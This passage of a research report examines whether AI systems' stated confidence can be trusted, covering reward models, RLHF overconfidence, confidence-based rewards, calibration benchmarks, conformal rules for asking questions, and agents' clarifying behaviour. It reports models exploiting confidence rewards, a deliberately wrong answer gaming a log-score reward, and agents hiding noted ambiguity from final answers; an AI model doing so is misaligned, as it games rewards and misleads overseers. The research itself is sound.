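The ECE doesn't distinguish the second machine from the third, although only the third helps in choosing between actions. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

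### Reward models

Reward models output probabilities about what people prefer, so their calibration directly affects how far a system's stated uncertainty about its objective can be trusted. *RewardUQ* compares four designs: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters (small trainable additions to a network's layers), dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, using language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

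Each design gives an answer a score and a margin of doubt. Suppose one answer's score lies between 2 and 4 and another's between 0.5 and 1.5. The gap between them is then at least 0.5 and at most 3.5, so the probability that people prefer the first answer is between 62% and 97% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers count this as a confident prediction because the two ranges don't overlap. They favour reward models that make many correct confident predictions and few incorrect ones.

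The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on the smallest dataset. Both designs keep the underlying network fixed, and both did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. As models grew, accuracy generally rose or levelled off, and gains in the combined score for accuracy and confidence shrank. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to overconfidence in the larger models.

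The ECE was typically below 0.10, so stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by less than ten percentage points on average. That is fairly accurate, but a system that states 97% when the actual frequency is 87% would still act alone in the example above. The error of the stated ranges was typically below 0.04, but this measure is more lenient. It penalises a range only when the actual frequency falls outside it, so a model that always answered "between 0 and 100%" would have zero error.

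Like the tests of UARM, these involved no reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether calibration survives it.

### How training changes a language model's confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, usually with the logarithmic score as its loss. This is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities. Preference training has a different objective. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before preference training and much less closely after it.

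RLHF can make a model overconfident. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, r(y) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher and λ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. The model then gives answer A about 95% of the time, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

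Training on mathematics and programming often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model then does best by always giving its most likely answer, and its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training makes models overconfident.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

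y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p. At p = 0.8, honesty earns 0.64 and a claim of certainty earns 0.60. Under the plain reward, both earn 0.8.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, a model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 if it stated 30% confidence. It could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Brier score closes this loophole because its range is limited. Doubling the weight of the Brier term would reopen the loophole, because the expected reward for stating 30% confidence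 would fall to 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

*RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the reward of accuracy minus Brier score and also uses the confidence that the model expresses in its reasoning. But the reward requires a known correct answer, which developers have for a mathematics problem but usually not for a user's wishes. It also trains only what the model states, so a separate decision to act or ask may not follow the stated confidence.

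### What current models' stated confidence is worth

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with a stated confidence required for each answer. Someone who guesses between four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

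Two models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Sánchez also had six leading models search a folder of financial documents. When a question needed five linked look-ups and the folder contained irrelevant files, the models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez audited the grading program and found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the program marked answers.

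The largest recent error comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After the researchers removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model resolved nine, with computer-checked proofs, where its own probabilities implied about 54:

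| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated chance of resolution and the share of conjectures resolved, weighted by the number of conjectures, was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every conjecture would have scored. The stated chances were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75% were about three times as likely to be resolved as the rest.

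The model chose the conjectures itself, which probably made the gap larger. Even if its estimates were right on average over all open problems, the problems it rated above 50% would include many that it had overrated. An agent that selects actions by its own estimates has the same problem. If its estimates of ten equally good actions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and it picks the action with the highest estimate, it overrates that action by 1.5 on average, unless it discounts extreme estimates as Bayes' rule would.

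Developers can correct a consistent bias in a model's stated confidence. If the model has been right 40% of the time when it stated 80%, they can read its 80% as 40%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such correction is necessary because a stated confidence is just more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence. It also cites evidence that even informative self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, where a correction learned from familiar data may no longer work.

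### Confidence about facts and about wishes

These three studies measured confidence about answers that don't depend on the user, but the off-switch argument depends on the system having a calibrated probability of what the person wants. The flight assistant could have every price and departure time right and still be wrong about whether its customer cares more about money or time.

When a system reports high confidence in an answer, it usually assumes that it has understood the request correctly. Suppose an assistant is 98% sure that its code does what it thinks the user wants, but there is only a 60% chance that it understood the user correctly. If a misreading always makes the code useless, the chance that the user gets what they want is 0.98 × 0.6, or about 59%. A user who saw only the 98% figure would be misled, even if both probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

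Good calibration about facts is weak evidence of good calibration about what a user wants, because a model can give well-calibrated probabilities for factual questions without accounting for other ways to read a request. Evidence from reward models is more relevant, but the comparisons they are trained on usually reflect what raters in general prefer, not what one user wants today. A direct test would have the assistant assign a probability to each reading of a request and then ask the user which was right, though this would work only for users who had already made up their minds.

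### Turning doubt into questions

An assistant with trustworthy probabilities could use a simple rule. If it has a probability p of having understood the request, a misunderstanding loses L and a question costs c, it should ask whenever (1 − p)L is greater than c, or

p < 1 − c/L

Suppose a misunderstanding wastes an hour, and asking a question takes three minutes and always prevents it. The assistant should then ask when the probability that it has understood the request is below 95%. If it estimates that probability at 98% when it is really 80%, it doesn't ask, and it wastes 12 minutes on average to save three. For a mistake a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.95%, so one fixed threshold can't suit both cases. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing how agents decide when to use tools, describe threshold methods as simple but brittle, and trained policies as resource-intensive but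 better adapted to their domain.

Conformal prediction, which UARM used for intervals around ratings, can set a threshold without calibrated probabilities. *CAS* (2026) sets out the standard recipe, which works as follows for an assistant that must choose between readings of a request:

1. The developers collect past requests, say 99, for which they know what the user wanted.
2. They give each request a score: 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the correct reading.
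3. For an error rate of 10%, they take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new request, the assistant keeps every reading with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 15%. It acts if one reading is left and asks if there are several.

If someone asks the assistant to clean up a folder, it might give a probability of 70% to deleting temporary files, 20% to sorting the files and 10% to removing old versions. Two readings pass, so it asks which one the person meant. If the probabilities were 92%, 5% and 3%, only the first reading would pass and the assistant would act on it. As with UARM's intervals, at least 90% of the sets of passing readings will contain the correct one on average, as long as new requests are like the old ones. An overconfident assistant often gives the correct reading a very low probability, which raises the 90th score, so the sets grow and the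 assistant asks more often.

Researchers have applied this idea to robots and chatbots. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses such sets to decide whether a robot should act or ask its user, and calibrates on whole sequences of steps because the steps depend on each other. *Conf-Gen* (2026) guarantees, with a probability that the developer chooses, that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers, though a higher probability means more questions.

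*From Debate to Decision* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers the sets as a whole, not the cases in which only one option is left. Suppose an assistant acts without asking on 50 of 100 requests, and all ten errors that the guarantee allows fall among those 50. One in five of its unsupervised actions is then wrong, even though the guarantee holds. The guarantee also does not automatically cover a system that repeats the procedure and stops as soon as one option remains, as an assistant that keeps asking questions might do.

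Calibration is also harder to maintain over long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so the later steps no longer resemble the calibration data. Even calibrating each step doesn't calibrate confidence in the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 67% if errors are independent. That chance can range from 60%, if errors never coincide, to 98%, if they always do.

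### Whether models ask

Language models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the models were just asked to answer, direct answers usually made up more than 95% of their responses. Even the model that asked the most clarifying questions did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant passages.

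Newer agents differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested whether agents ask questions at the right times. They took 51 data-science tasks and made the goal ambiguous by adding a second column that the agent could plausibly be meant to predict. When they weren't invited to ask questions, five agents chose the wrong column in 39–63% of runs, about what guessing would give. They mentioned the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers, even when they had acknowledged it in their working notes. When each agent could ask a truthful helper one question, they predicted the right column in 71–96%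 of runs, up from 26–55%.

The agents could use an answer but often couldn't tell when they needed one. When instructions encouraged questions, agents asked unnecessary ones on clear tasks, often about style. Stricter instructions worked well for some agents on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, asked on 94% of ambiguous tasks and on no clear ones. But in a second test, which left out how the work would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked under the strict instructions. Prompts can change how often agents ask, but they don't reliably make agents ask about the right things.

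The largest recent test is Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, from October. They ran five current models in four agent programs, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and six versions with a vague or missing goal, context or constraint, which made 20,160 runs in all. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by giving each run that asked the average result of the same system on the complete task:

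| What was unclear | Task finished | Rules followed | Both | Estimated gain in "both" from the questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Constraint, vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

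The result in the last row is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it. The results for vague constraints are more informative, because the agents still finished most of these tasks but broke the rules in more than half of the runs and rarely asked about them. Unlike an unclear goal, an unclear rule doesn't get in the way of the work, so an agent can finish without resolving its uncertainty about the rule. This is a serious problem for the deference argument, which needs machines to check before they do something a person would forbid.

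Success on tasks with full information was a poor guide to success on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full information and worst on average without it. How often agents asked questions also depended on the program they ran in. With the same five models, agents asked in 27% of the unclear runs in one program and 9–11% in the other three. As with Composer, how often an agent asks questions is therefore a poor measure of its doubt.

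### Rare, costly and unfamiliar cases

A system can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in the cases where errors do the most harm. Suppose a system assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 decisions and is right in 9,850 of 9,900 routine cases and 50 of 100 unusual ones. It is right in exactly 99% of all cases, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Slight underconfidence in the routine cases cancels out extreme overconfidence in the unusual ones. If each routine error loses 1 point and each unusual one loses 1,000, the routine errors lose 50 points in total and the unusual ones lose 50,000.

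Checking each kind of case separately can reveal such errors. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) found that a single conformal threshold covered some types of request better than others, and the researchers set a separate threshold for each type. But developers can do this only for types they have thought of and have enough data on.

The amount of data needed grows with the stakes. If the bad outcome in the first example were −1,000 instead of −10, and the person still erred 10% of the time, the machine should act alone only if the chance of the good outcome is above 99.94%. To confirm this with 95% confidence, developers would need about 5,400 similar cases without a failure. They can collect that many file edits, but not that many attempts to shut down a power station or delete a company's records.

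For rare actions where a mistake would do serious harm, a system's stated confidence of 99.95% is mostly extrapolation from easier cases. Developers would do better to require human approval for these actions however confident the system is, and to use confidence thresholds only for decisions that are common enough to check and where mistakes do little harm.
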